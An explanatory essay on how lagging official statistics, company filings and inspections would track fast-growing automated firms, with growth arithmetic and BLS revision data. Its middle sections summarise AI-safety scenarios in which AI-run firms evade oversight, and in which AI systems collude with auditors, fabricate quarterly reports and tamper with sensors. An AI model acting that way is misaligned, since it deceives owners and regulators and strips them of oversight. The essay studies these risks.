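# How economic statistics and regulatory reporting lag behind fast-growing automated firms

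## How official statistics, company filings and inspections are timed

Governments track companies in three main ways. Statistical agencies survey businesses and combine the answers with tax and other records to produce totals such as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces. Companies file accounts with regulators. Inspectors examine some firms directly, on the premises or through their records. The information from all three is about the past. In the United States, a monthly jobs figure is about three weeks old when it is published, and a large company's quarterly balance sheet is up to six weeks old. The most complete data on American business come out once every five years.

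Those intervals suit firms that hire, build and borrow at human speed. Automated firms, in which AI systems make most operating decisions and do most of the work, might change faster. Between one filing and the next, such a firm could add capacity by copying software, set up subsidiaries and move contracts among them, or enter a new line of business. An agency would then be applying its rules based on records of a firm that had since grown several times larger or changed its structure or business, and an auditor might find no employee able to reconstruct what had happened. How serious this is depends on how old the records are and how fast the firm changes.

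### GDP and the surveys behind it

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts, the official measure of the country's output, income and spending, which include GDP. According to BEA's (2016) guide to its methods, about 100 economists draw on more than 300 public and private sources to produce the estimates. They publish a first, "advance" estimate of GDP about a month after the quarter ends. Some of the data do not exist yet, so the economists fill the gaps with projections based on other sources and, in some cases, historical trends. A second estimate follows a month later and a third a month after that. BEA's *Release Schedule* listed the first two estimates for the fourth quarter of 2024 for 30 January and 27 February 2025.

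BEA keeps revising GDP after the third estimate. An annual update, now released in the fall according to BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*, adds annual survey and tax data and opens at least the three most recent years to revision. About every five years, a comprehensive update follows the economic census, the Census Bureau's most complete survey of businesses, and may change figures as far back as 1929. BEA released the sixteenth comprehensive update in September 2023, according to Marketplace's *The monumental task of measuring the GDP over and over again* (2023).

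Monthly surveys are much quicker. In *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, Manning and Mance describe the payroll survey they help run at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Each month, BLS asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with some 622,000 worksites, for their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. It publishes the national result at the start of the following month and later corrects it against a nearly complete count, a step known as a benchmark revision.

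Annual surveys collect more detail but take far longer to enter GDP estimates. BEA noted after its 2011 revision that the 2009 surveys of manufacturers and retailers had entered GDP only in July 2011. That was about nineteen months after the end of 2009. The same revision included the 2010 survey of service industries, so the lag varies considerably by sector.

Official statistics are not designed for supervising individual firms. Statistical agencies promise respondents confidentiality and publish totals, and a single automated firm would have to be enormous to affect GDP noticeably. The statistics could show a whole sector of such firms, provided that surveys reach them and agencies classify them under a recognisable heading.

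### Company accounts

Company filings cover individual firms and follow a legal timetable. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires most companies with publicly traded securities to file three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K, which also covers the fourth quarter. Deadlines depend on the value of the shares held by outside investors. Companies with at least $700 million in such shares have 60 days to file the annual report, those with between $75 million and $700 million have 75 days, and smaller ones have 90. Quarterly reports are due in 40 days for the two larger groups and 45 for the smallest. A proposal by the SEC (2026) would give the very smallest companies longer.

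Quarterly reports give more recent figures than annual reports, but those figures are checked less thoroughly. An independent auditor gives an opinion on the annual statements, while an accountant only reviews the quarterly ones. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains that such a review provides no basis for an opinion on whether the statements are fair. A company must report certain events, such as a major acquisition or a change of auditor, on Form 8-K within four business days, but rapid growth in the ordinary course of business is not one of those events.

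Other countries allow more time. According to the same SEC document, the European Union and the United Kingdom dropped mandatory quarterly reports in the 2010s, and Japan did so in 2024. Listed companies in the EU and the UK have three months to publish a half-year report and four months to publish an annual one. A foreign company listed in New York effectively has to file one half-year report and has six months to do so, which means American investors may not see its 30 June balance sheet until 31 December.

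All of these rules apply to companies that have sold securities to the public. Most private companies in the United States publish no accounts, though they file tax returns and whatever their industry's regulator requires. British private companies must publish accounts within nine months of their year end, so a small firm's latest public balance sheet may be 21 months old the day before the next one appears. An automated firm that raised its money privately would publish accounts on this slower schedule, or not at all, however large its business had become.

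### Inspections

Inspections go deeper than filings because examiners can ask follow-up questions and open records that the firm did not choose to submit, but inspections are less frequent. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured US bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors, annually inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients and inspects other firms at least every three years.

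Most businesses have no such schedule. A workplace inspector may come only after an accident or a complaint, and many firms never see one. Where examinations are regular, supervisors usually collect periodic returns between them, so they have recent figures but an older understanding of how the firm works. US banks, for example, file a detailed return each quarter, generally within 30 days. For an automated firm, the supervisor's understanding would be less reliable than the figures. The balance sheet might arrive on time even though the systems that produced it had changed since an outsider last examined them.

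### Six delays between an event and a response

It helps to separate the delays, because different people control them and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The first delay is the wait for the reference period to end, which is the month, quarter or year that a figure describes. A sale on 2 January falls in a quarter that ends on 31 March, so almost three months pass before anyone starts to compile the quarterly accounts that include it. Collecting the data then takes time because firms have to close their books and survey staff have to chase late answers. Publishing takes further time because agencies check and combine the returns and hold them for a date fixed in advance, and companies take their statements through accountants and directors. The SEC's deadline of 40 or 45 days covers both collecting and publishing. A firm run by software could presumably close its books every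 night, so automation might shorten both stages, but the firm would not have to file any sooner.

Revision is the delay that readers of statistics most easily forget, because they already have a number. Estimates for the fourth quarter of 2008, when the financial crisis was at its worst, show how much a figure can change. The table gives estimates of US GDP growth in that quarter, adjusted for inflation and expressed as an annual rate (how much output would change in a year if it kept changing at the same pace).

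| Estimate as of | Growth, percent |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2009 | -3.8 |
| 27 February 2009 | -6.2 |
| 26 March 2009 | -6.3 |
| Before the July 2011 revision | -6.8 |
| 29 July 2011 | -8.9 |
| December 2025 | -8.5 |

The last value comes from *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a table in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. When the annual rates are converted to changes within the quarter, output fell by about 1 percent in the first estimate and about 2.2 percent in the current one.

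The first large revision to the fourth-quarter 2008 GDP estimate came from one missing month of data. Moulton (2009), then the BEA official in charge of the national accounts, attached a table of key assumptions to the January release because the agency had only two of the three months of data for some series. The December figures turned out worse than assumed. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) attributed most of the change to inventories, exports and consumer spending on nondurable goods, and for exports it cited newly available Census data for December. The estimate barely changed in March, when BEA (2009) added revised inventory data. Later revisions had other causes, including annual surveys. BEA also observed that recessions weaken the source data, since some firms close and others answer only part of a survey or none of it.

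This was an extreme case. From 1996 to 2022, the average revision, ignoring its direction, was 0.5 percentage points from the first estimate to the second and 1.3 points from the first to the latest (BEA 2023). Upward and downward revisions nearly cancelled out. BEA also argues that its early estimates get the general picture right, and in 2008 they did. Both the old and the revised figures showed the deepest contraction since quarterly records began in 1947, with the same timing. The assumption about December failed because the economy had stopped behaving as it had in the autumn. If automated firms suddenly expanded, estimates that relied on past trends in the same way would probably be too low.

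Updating industry categories is slower still. Statistical agencies in the United States, Canada and Mexico code each business establishment by its main activity, using the North American Industry Classification System, which the three governments revise every five years. Until a new activity has its own code, its output is counted under an older industry, and the published tables don't show its growth separately. AI still has no code of its own. After a revision, agencies have to recode businesses and rebuild their data series. A revision can also reclassify firms whose business has not changed. The 2022 edition, for example, stopped separating store retailers from non-store retailers, so online sellers moved into the categories for the goods they sell.

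The Brookings commentary *Measuring a dynamic economy* points out that the data behind the headline job numbers record a worker's industry but not their occupation, and that the main survey of occupations cannot reliably show change over time. An employer that replaced its accountants with software and hired the same number of electricians would look the same in the headline data before and after, however often the data were published.

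The last delay is between officials learning a figure and acting on it. On the day of the -3.8 percent estimate, Romer (2009), in *Statement from Christina D. Romer, Chair, Council of Economic Advisors*, made the White House's case for fiscal stimulus and noted that a slight rise in inventories had softened the fall. Four weeks later, BEA's second estimate showed businesses had cut inventories by $19.9 billion at an annual rate. President Obama had signed the stimulus law ten days earlier, on 17 February. Officials could act on a poor number because other evidence, including the payrolls and unemployment rate Romer cited, agreed with it about the direction. That evidence didn't settle how large the response should be, since nobody yet knew how far output had fallen.

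Even with perfect daily data on automated firms, a regulator would generally have to write a proposal, invite comments, answer them and prepare for a possible lawsuit before changing a rule. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report half-yearly, and it took comments until 6 July. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still discussed the change as a proposal on 24 November.

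### The arithmetic of growth and age

How much a delay matters for a growing firm follows from a short calculation. Let A be the age of a figure, the time between the activity it describes and the day someone reads it. Let D be the firm's doubling time, how long it takes to double in size at its current rate of growth. Suppose the firm had size S on the date of the figure. Every stretch of length D multiplies that size by two, and a period of length A contains A/D such stretches, so the firm's size on the day of reading is S × 2^(A/D). Dividing by the recorded size S leaves

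true size / recorded size = 2^(A/D)

The ratio of a firm's current size to its recorded size depends on the age of the record relative to the firm's doubling time, not on how large the firm is. When the record is one doubling time old, the firm is twice as large as the record shows.

The ages come from the actual filing calendar. Kirkland & Ellis' *2024 SEC Filing Deadlines and Comfort Staleness Dates for Public Companies* (2023) lists 10 May 2024 as the deadline for large companies to file accounts for the quarter that ended on 31 March. A balance sheet filed that day was 40 days old. The next one was due on 9 August, by which time the March balance sheet, still the latest on file, was 131 days old. The last column below uses an age of one year, roughly how old the findings of an annual inspection are just before the next visit.

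| Firm doubles every | True size / recorded size at 40 days | At 131 days | At one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.08 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Six months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Three months | 1.4 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Month | 2.5 | 20 | 4,096 |

The quarterly system works fairly well for a firm that doubles in size every year, which is already very fast for a large company. When someone reads its out-of-date balance sheet, the firm is about 1.3 times its recorded size. If the firm doubles every month, it is about 20 times its recorded size, and a supervisor who judged it too small to need attention in May could be badly wrong by August.

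The latest balance sheet on file is oldest in late winter, because the annual report has a longer deadline than the quarterly ones. The balance sheet of 30 September 2023 was the latest available until 29 February 2024, when it was 152 days old, long enough for a firm doubling every month to grow by a factor of 32. Revenue figures are older than the balance sheet in the same report because they cover a whole quarter, whose midpoint is about six weeks before the closing date. On 9 August, the first-quarter sales of a firm doubling yearly therefore understated its current pace of sales by a factor of about 1.4, rather than the 1.3 obtained by measuring from the closing date.

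The formula can also be used to calculate the reporting speed a regulator would need. To keep a firm's true size within 10 percent of its recorded size, A can be at most about 0.14 times D, which is 50 days for a firm that doubles yearly and four days for one that doubles monthly. Quarterly reports cannot meet the four-day limit under any filing deadline, because the reference period alone is too long.

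These calculations assume that a firm grows steadily at rate D from the date of the figure to the day someone reads it, but fast growth usually slows as customers, capital, electricity or chips run short. The 4,096 in the table is best read as a sign that a company of any size could not keep doubling every month for a year, not as a forecast. The factor of 20 requires only about four months of such growth, which is more plausible for a small firm than for a large one.

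A more serious objection is that a regulator who holds two successive balance sheets can work out the growth rate and project it forward, much as BEA does for a missing month. If growth is steady, the projection will be right and the age of the data will do little harm. Old figures are dangerous mainly when the growth rate has changed since the last of them, and the formula then gives the wrong gap too, because its D comes from the past. The formula also doesn't cover reorganisation. A firm that splits into forty subsidiaries may keep exactly the same total size while every record of who owes what to whom goes out of date.

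### The agencies in 2025 and 2026

The usual timetable depends on agencies having enough staff to keep to it and on businesses answering their questions, and both have become less certain in the United States. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) described staff losses, funding shortfalls and threats to statistical integrity across the federal system. Nextgov's article on the report, *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its 'basic mission'* (2025), said that most of the 13 statistical agencies had lost between 20 and 30 percent of their staff since fiscal 2024, and that the education statistics agency had dismissed all but three employees.

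The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) still found substantially fewer staff, reduced purchasing power and significant gaps in leadership at federal statistical agencies. BLS and the Census Bureau, which together collect much of the data used to calculate GDP, were among the agencies hit hard. In *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, Heckman (2026) reports that experts said replacing the lost expertise would take time. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented think tank, argues in *Consequences of austerity* that funding cuts are undermining the reliability of BLS data.

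Falling response rates are a separate, older problem. Manning and Mance report that fewer businesses have answered the payroll survey in the 2020s than before. Response is also declining in the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, and in October 2026 a Census Bureau notice carried by Newsroom America announced a webinar on modernising that survey. With fewer replies, the first estimate still comes out on time, but it leaves more to correct in later revisions. The estimate is only noisier if firms that do not reply grow at about the same pace as those that do. If fast-growing automated firms turned out to be less likely to reply than others, early figures would be consistently too low.

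The government shutdown of October and November 2025 delayed some releases and cancelled others. BEA (2025) cancelled the advance estimate of third-quarter GDP and issued two estimates instead of the usual three, the first on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended. BEA (2026) then moved the first estimate of fourth-quarter GDP from 29 January to 20 February because the source data would not be ready. The Census Bureau's *Advance Economic Indicators Press Release Schedule* shows that its early report on December moved from 28 January to 19 February. October's consumer price index never appeared, as Newsquawk's *Updated US Data Schedule following resumption of government activity* (2025) recorded, and price collectors could not collect October's in-store prices retroactively.

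A GDP estimate that comes 54 days late is a minor problem in an economy that grows by a few percent a year. If a sector doubled every month, that delay would multiply the ratio of its true size to its recorded size by another 3.4.

By the summer of 2026 GDP releases were back to their usual spacing, and BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) announced that the annual updates of the national, industry and regional accounts would for the first time begin on the same day, 30 September. Thinner staffing has evidently not stopped the agency from meeting its main dates. According to the American Statistical Association, part of the damage is to the agencies' capacity to innovate. They would need that capacity to design categories and surveys for new kinds of firms.

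## The scenario: automated companies that trade mainly with one another

AI safety researchers have mainly used fictional scenarios to describe how automated firms might escape oversight. Each scenario follows one possible course of events in enough detail for others to criticize it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a "production web", a group of automated companies that supply one another with everything they need. The scenario ends in human extinction, but its earlier stages matter more for statistics and regulation, because that is when boards and governments lose track of what the companies are doing, even as goods become cheaper and more plentiful.

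### The production web

In this scenario, rival technology companies first sell "management assistants", software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let the software direct their staff. Companies then start to do without managers, in some cases including the chief executive, and those that keep them fall behind their competitors. Little would be hidden at this point, because employees still know what they did and on whose instructions, a director or an inspector can question them, and the firm looks much the same in payroll and tax records. But fewer people can explain why the firm made a particular decision.

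One company then builds a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave on generous terms, with software and robots. Job statistics should show the departures after the usual delay. After that, headcount no longer indicates a firm's size, because a booming automated firm and a failing one may both have almost no employees.

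By this time the automated companies do much of their business with one another. They include materials, real estate, construction and utility companies, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything if they have the materials, a site and electricity. Together they can operate without any outside input. The public and regulators see very cheap products, and regulators struggle to work out how the companies make so much at such low cost.

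Critch describes each company's aim loosely as maximising production in its industry. More precisely, the aim is whatever resulted when developers tuned a large network of numerical parameters for productive business practices, and nobody can work it out by inspecting the parameters. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, leaving auditors no transactions in ordinary money to follow. The directors, "concerned and overwhelmed", cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts offer little help because competition law is concerned with whether consumers are worse off, and consumers have never paid less. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend too heavily on the companies to shut them down.

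Critch wrote two variations to show that the order of events hardly matters. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, which is more useful for thinking about regulation, the banks also automate and payments can still be traced. Governments demand more frequent and more detailed reports from the companies and their banks, covering what they spend and how that spending serves their objectives and society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their GDP and exports boom. Stricter countries either follow or decline in importance. The official statistics capture the growth correctly, and officials have plenty of information but a strong reason not to act on it. Faster reporting might have helped against the companies with their own currencies, but it would do little to stop governments from competing to attract companies.

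Critch later revised the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). In this version, the companies learn their aims by imitating human business leaders, and end up with a blend of profit, size, market share and status. There are no digital currencies, and auditors fail simply because they have no "easily accessible human-legible paper trails". This makes the story more plausible, since governments would presumably notice a new payment system and could try to ban it. Critch and Russell point to American food and drug law as a precedent for regulation. Shoppers cannot taste small amounts of lead, so regulators test and classify products, and grocers and pharmacies have to keep legible records.

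### Good figures and lost control

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a hypothetical world with far more reporting than any regulator requires today. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction, and automated funds invest in them based on audits by other AI systems. At first people can follow what is happening. Then factory designs and investment arguments become too complicated to assess, so people judge by results instead, such as whether their savings grow and whether customers like the product.

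Judging AI systems by their results soon goes wrong. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and produces an excellent fourth-quarter report with no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly by penalising the systems whenever a later correction exposes a false figure, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras and sensors that a fraud would have to fool all of them. These measures stop the known kinds of fraud, but the training has taught the systems to avoid only the trouble that will eventually be detected. Meanwhile, automated factories come to make mostly parts for other automated factories. Chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants, and investigators who take a factory apart cannot tell what the machines are for. Eventually the systems tamper with the sensors, and no report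 records it.

This scenario is not Christiano's main forecast. He assumed that alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people want, would be harder, society's response more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that the events would take between 3 and 30 years in all, and set the story near the fast end.

The sensors report continuously, but even when a figure is only seconds old, people cannot tell whether it means what it appears to mean. Late statistics do not cause this failure, so faster reporting would not fix it.

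People could lose influence over the economy and government even if the official figures were accurate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending equals about 70 percent, so people mostly produce things for other people. If AI takes over the work, wages shrink, and people have less power to direct production through their spending. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue. They expect that GDP might grow quickly throughout, and that public services might even improve, which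 would make the loss of influence harder to notice.

As one remedy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount those systems spend without supervision. Each measure would be difficult to define. For example, if an executive approves an AI recommendation she can't evaluate, it's unclear whether the decision should count as hers.

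Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts like this one show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, he argues, whereas organised groups have often slowed or redirected technological change. He thinks the largest disruptions may come as much from people's expectation of advanced AI as from the AI itself. The criticism is fair, and it weakens the case that late statistics would be decisive, because workers who lose their jobs know it without waiting for official figures. But opponents still need a way to tell which warnings are true. In Christiano's story they lose it because AI watchdogs can make anything sound alarming, so people stop listening.

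### Four claims that evidence can test

These scenarios combine several failures that could happen separately. Four of the failures involve firms and records, and ordinary companies already provide some evidence on each.

One problem is that a firm can grow substantially between the date its figures describe and the date supervisors read them. Filing dates and growth rates can both be measured, so the main uncertainty is whether old figures or something else has misled supervisors of very fast-growing firms in practice.

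Reorganisation might also distort the statistics, even at a firm that is not growing. When a company moves assets, contracts or its legal home from one unit to another, its activity can be recorded under the wrong industry or country. The open questions are how much distortion a handful of firms can cause and how long statisticians take to detect it.

The production web scenario depends most heavily on the claim that records stop being legible. Even if every ledger, contract and log exists, a competent outsider may be unable to work out what happened. One practical test is to give an examiner the records, pick a transaction, and see whether the examiner can reconstruct it and at what cost. The result could differ if the examiner has AI tools, provided that somebody can check the tools' work.

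Finally, a firm can grow unnoticed only if nothing else reveals its growth. Production uses electricity, chips, buildings and materials, and outsiders usually sell these or issue permits for them. Critch's companies supply one another, so they need fewer outside sellers, but a power station is hard to conceal. Regulators in his story do notice that the companies are producing an enormous amount, but they cannot explain how.

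The four claims are not equally important. Old accounts matter less if electricity use reveals a firm's growth, because a regulator still knows which firm to visit. Illegible records are a more serious problem, because the visit will achieve little even if the accounts are recent. The decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires none of the four claims, because people could lose influence even if accurate statistics showed it happening.

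### Whether automated firms would keep their owners informed

Christiano's main objection to the production web was that Critch had not explained why the shareholders lose out. In the comments under Critch's post, he accepted that a company whose AI systems were aligned with its owners would automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but said it would then use the proceeds as its owners wished. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive would not discuss the situation openly with the board, since the approaching catastrophe would harm the company too.

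Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. At first the AI chief executive checks in regularly and the directors correct its course. Then they notice that the meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, so they tell the AI to consult them less. It warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less closely, and they tell it to carry on. Every board would like all the others to stop reducing consultation, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which Critch attributed partly to antitrust law, since it restricts agreements between competitors.

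Christiano did not accept that such a system was aligned. He considered a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they want to be a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. He also doubted that owners who showed restraint would fall very far behind their competitors. He estimated that if one owner saved and reinvested 95 percent of income while the average owner reinvested 99 percent, the first owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his argument.) Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried that in the early years organisations that cared only about power might quickly outcompete the rest.

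Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work a check-in would involve. If a single team could do one in a couple of days, a system that skipped a few would start off only slightly misaligned, as Critch supposed. If a check-in took a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. An outside auditor would have to do a similar amount of work, probably with less access. Evidence about how long people take to reconstruct an AI system's decisions is therefore relevant both to this disagreement and to whether records are legible.

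Even if Christiano is right, the explanations would go to the owners. An AI manager loyal to its shareholders might tell them everything but tell the tax authority only what the law requires, as plenty of human managers do. Regulators would still depend on disclosure rules and inspections. One commenter was more optimistic about governments, arguing that the major powers already regulate companies for far less serious reasons than extinction and that their own aligned AI advisers would warn them.

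Critch has since put more emphasis on people who would see what was happening and accept it. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, Critch (2024) gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would die out after gradually ceding control of the economy to AI, on top of a 35 percent chance of extinction through losing control of one of the first highly capable systems. He expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to willingly tolerate the gradual process and temporarily gain power from it. These numbers are his personal judgement and are not derived from a model. A reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task would be agreeing that it was coming. On that view, reliable measurement of automated industry would still matter a great deal.

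### How fast automated industry could double

The production web scenario doesn't specify a growth rate, so it can't tell us whether its companies would grow too fast for quarterly accounts to track. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated a rate for physical industry in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He assumed AI that can do the work people do, including controlling robots, and no other new technology.

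A version with a single good shows the reasoning. Let r be the value of new goods that one dollar's worth of plant produces in a year, after paying for materials and wear. Let s be the share of those goods that owners turn into more plant. The stock of plant then grows at the rate s × r, and its doubling time in years is

D = ln 2 / (s × r) ≈ 0.69 / (s × r)

If r is 0.69 and companies reinvest everything, plant doubles in a year. In today's economy s is small, because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots can build robots, the shortage of workers disappears and s can rise.

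Binder did the calculation for 402 industries at once, using John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Output doubled roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, it doubled in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output took 20 months to double. Growth would start more slowly because the machine tools needed to make robots are scarce. In a simpler model that begins from the present economy, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

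Binder did not find any mineral shortage that would stop the expansion. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Some jobs might be hard to automate, but if people still had to do one task in twenty, they could move to it from the other nineteen, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Political limits are harder to calculate. Binder expects regulation to slow the process without stopping it, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours. Critch's version with automated banks relies on the same competition between governments.

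Solar power may also limit growth, because a panel takes time to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, and an industry that runs on panels cannot double much faster than that. Readers debated this limit in the comments on *The industrial explosion*, a 2025 essay from the research organisation Forethought. One argued that no law of physics fixes this payback time at a year rather than a day or two, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double that quickly. That argument is about what technology might eventually achieve, and factories that had to use today's panels would still be limited by the panels' current payback time.

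Robot production is growing much more slowly than Binder's automated economy would grow. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, it doubles about every three years on average across the main types. Production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but manufacturers made only about 16,000 of them in 2025. They made about 570,000 robotic arms, a number that would take eight years to double at the recent trend.

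Quarterly accounts could roughly keep up with an industry that doubled every year, but slower sources would be much less accurate. A five-year-old economic census would understate such an industry by a factor of 32. Binder's calculation, published in August 2026, used input-output tables for 2017, the latest available at that level of detail. An industry that had doubled every year since 2017 would have become about 500 times larger.

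A single firm can grow much faster than industry as a whole, because it can take customers from rivals, buy other companies or run more copies of its software on rented computers. Physical limits on building factories and power stations slow its growth only when it needs new ones. A new firm can also double in size fastest while it is still very small, before a statistical agency has added it to the list of businesses to survey.

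## US job counts and the firms they have not yet found

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cannot include a new firm in its monthly payroll survey until the firm is at least a year old. BLS adds an estimate for these newer firms to the published job count and later checks the total against tax records. Those checks show how well an agency can measure firms it has not yet found. They cover ordinary employers, so the results apply to automated firms only to the extent that those firms hire people.

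### How BLS estimates jobs outside its sample

BLS draws the survey sample from a business register built on unemployment-insurance tax accounts, which nearly all employers must have. The agency sorts private employers by state, industry and number of employees (Bureau of Labor Statistics, handbook chapter *Current Employment Statistics*). It always includes accounts with 1,000 or more employees and chooses among most of the others at random, taking a smaller share of the small ones. If BLS samples one in every 100 small firms, each sampled firm's answers count 100 times. Firms with fewer than ten employees hold nearly three quarters of the accounts but only about a tenth of private jobs, so a survey meant to measure total employment can sample a small share of them.

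Each month, BLS works out how fast employment grew at the establishments that reported both this month and last month. As Decker (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, it applies that growth to the previous month's estimate for the industry and adds a forecast for new and closing firms:

jobs this month = jobs last month × growth at matched establishments + birth-death forecast

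Suppose an industry had 100,000 jobs last month, the matched establishments grew by 0.2 percent, and the forecast adds 150 jobs. The new estimate is 100,350. Next month's calculation starts from that number, so errors accumulate until BLS corrects the level.

The matched comparison leaves out firms that have just opened and firms that have just closed. In effect, BLS assumes that the new firms have hired about as many people as the closing firms let go. When a café with ten employees closes, it drops out of the comparison, but its ten jobs stay in the total and grow at the same rate as the rest of the industry. This also means BLS does not have to decide whether a firm that did not answer has closed or merely ignored the questionnaire.

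New firms have historically created more jobs than this offset allows for, and the birth-death model forecasts the difference. BLS repeats the offsetting calculation on about five years of tax records and measures how far it misses the true count each month. It then projects those gaps forward with an ARIMA model, a standard method for extending a series from its past values and seasonal pattern. The tax records normally end nine months before the month being estimated, according to BLS's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The method works well when openings and closings follow their usual pattern, but BLS warns of large errors when the trend changes sharply. Since the January 2026 estimates, BLS has also used the current month's job growth in the sample to adjust the forecast.

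The forecasts are large compared with the changes in employment that people watch. For October 2026, BLS's *CES Net Birth-Death Model* lists a forecast of 412,000 jobs, while employment rose by 1,023,000 before seasonal adjustment. Decker calculates that forecasts accounted for more than 70 percent of the private job gains that BLS initially published for the year to March 2025. The share was so high partly because total gains were small. The forecasts are based on how new and closing firms behaved in the past. If new firms began to run on software and hire fewer people, the forecasts would tend to overstate job growth until newer tax records brought them down.

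### From opening day to the corrected count

Employers report their staff and wages to state agencies every quarter, and BLS combines these reports into a count covering about 97 percent of jobs within the survey's scope. BLS estimates the remaining 3 percent from other records, such as those of the Railroad Retirement Board. The table follows an imaginary firm that hired its first employees in April 2025.

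| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The firm hires its first employees |
| May 2025 | BLS publishes the April job count, covering the firm only through the offset and the forecast |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Tax records for April become available for updating the register |
| Summer 2026 | BLS draws a supplementary sample of new firms and may select this one |
| 28 August 2026 | BLS publishes a preliminary comparison of the survey with tax records for March 2026 |
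| February 2027 | BLS is due to correct the official job count to match the records for March 2026 |

*BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025) reports a delay of seven to nine months before tax records can update the register. BLS then needs time to select firms, persuade them to take part and check their first answers. The firm in the table waits 22 months for the official series to reflect its actual hiring. A firm that opened in February 2026 would wait only 12 months, because BLS corrects the series once a year, for March.

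A firm that closes within its first year may never be eligible for the sample. An automated firm could trade for eight months, move its contracts to a successor and close before the survey reached it, although its payroll taxes would leave a record if it had employees. In a separate series on openings and closings, BLS waits three quarters before it publishes a closing as a permanent "death", because some businesses shut only for a season, according to its *Handbook of Methods*.

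In its yearly correction, BLS replaces the March estimate with the tax-based count and spreads the difference evenly over the preceding months. If the March figure was 598,000 too high, the agency takes about 50,000 off the first month, 100,000 off the second and so on. It then recalculates the months after March from the new level. The procedure corrects the number of jobs but, as Decker points out, adds little information about when employers created them. If a group of new firms did all its hiring in one month and the survey missed some of it, the revised series would spread the missed hiring over the year.

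### What the last three revisions found

BLS announces a preliminary revision in late summer and the final one the following February. It publishes the final revision both with and without adjustment for regular seasonal changes in employment. The preliminary revision is unadjusted, so it should be compared with the unadjusted final one.

| Month checked | Preliminary | Final, unadjusted | Final, seasonally adjusted |
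|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | -818,000 | -598,000 | -589,000 |
| March 2025 | -911,000 | -862,000 | -898,000 |
| March 2026 | -79,000 | due February 2027 | due February 2027 |

BLS published the preliminary figure for March 2025 in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) and the final unadjusted figure in its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The 2024 preliminary figure and the seasonally adjusted 2025 figure come from a Reuters table (2026).

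The final revisions for 2024 and 2025 came to about half a percent of all jobs, a small error for a survey published within weeks, but they were large relative to job growth. The correction BLS made in February 2026 cut growth during 2025 from 584,000 jobs to 181,000 (Reuters, 2026).

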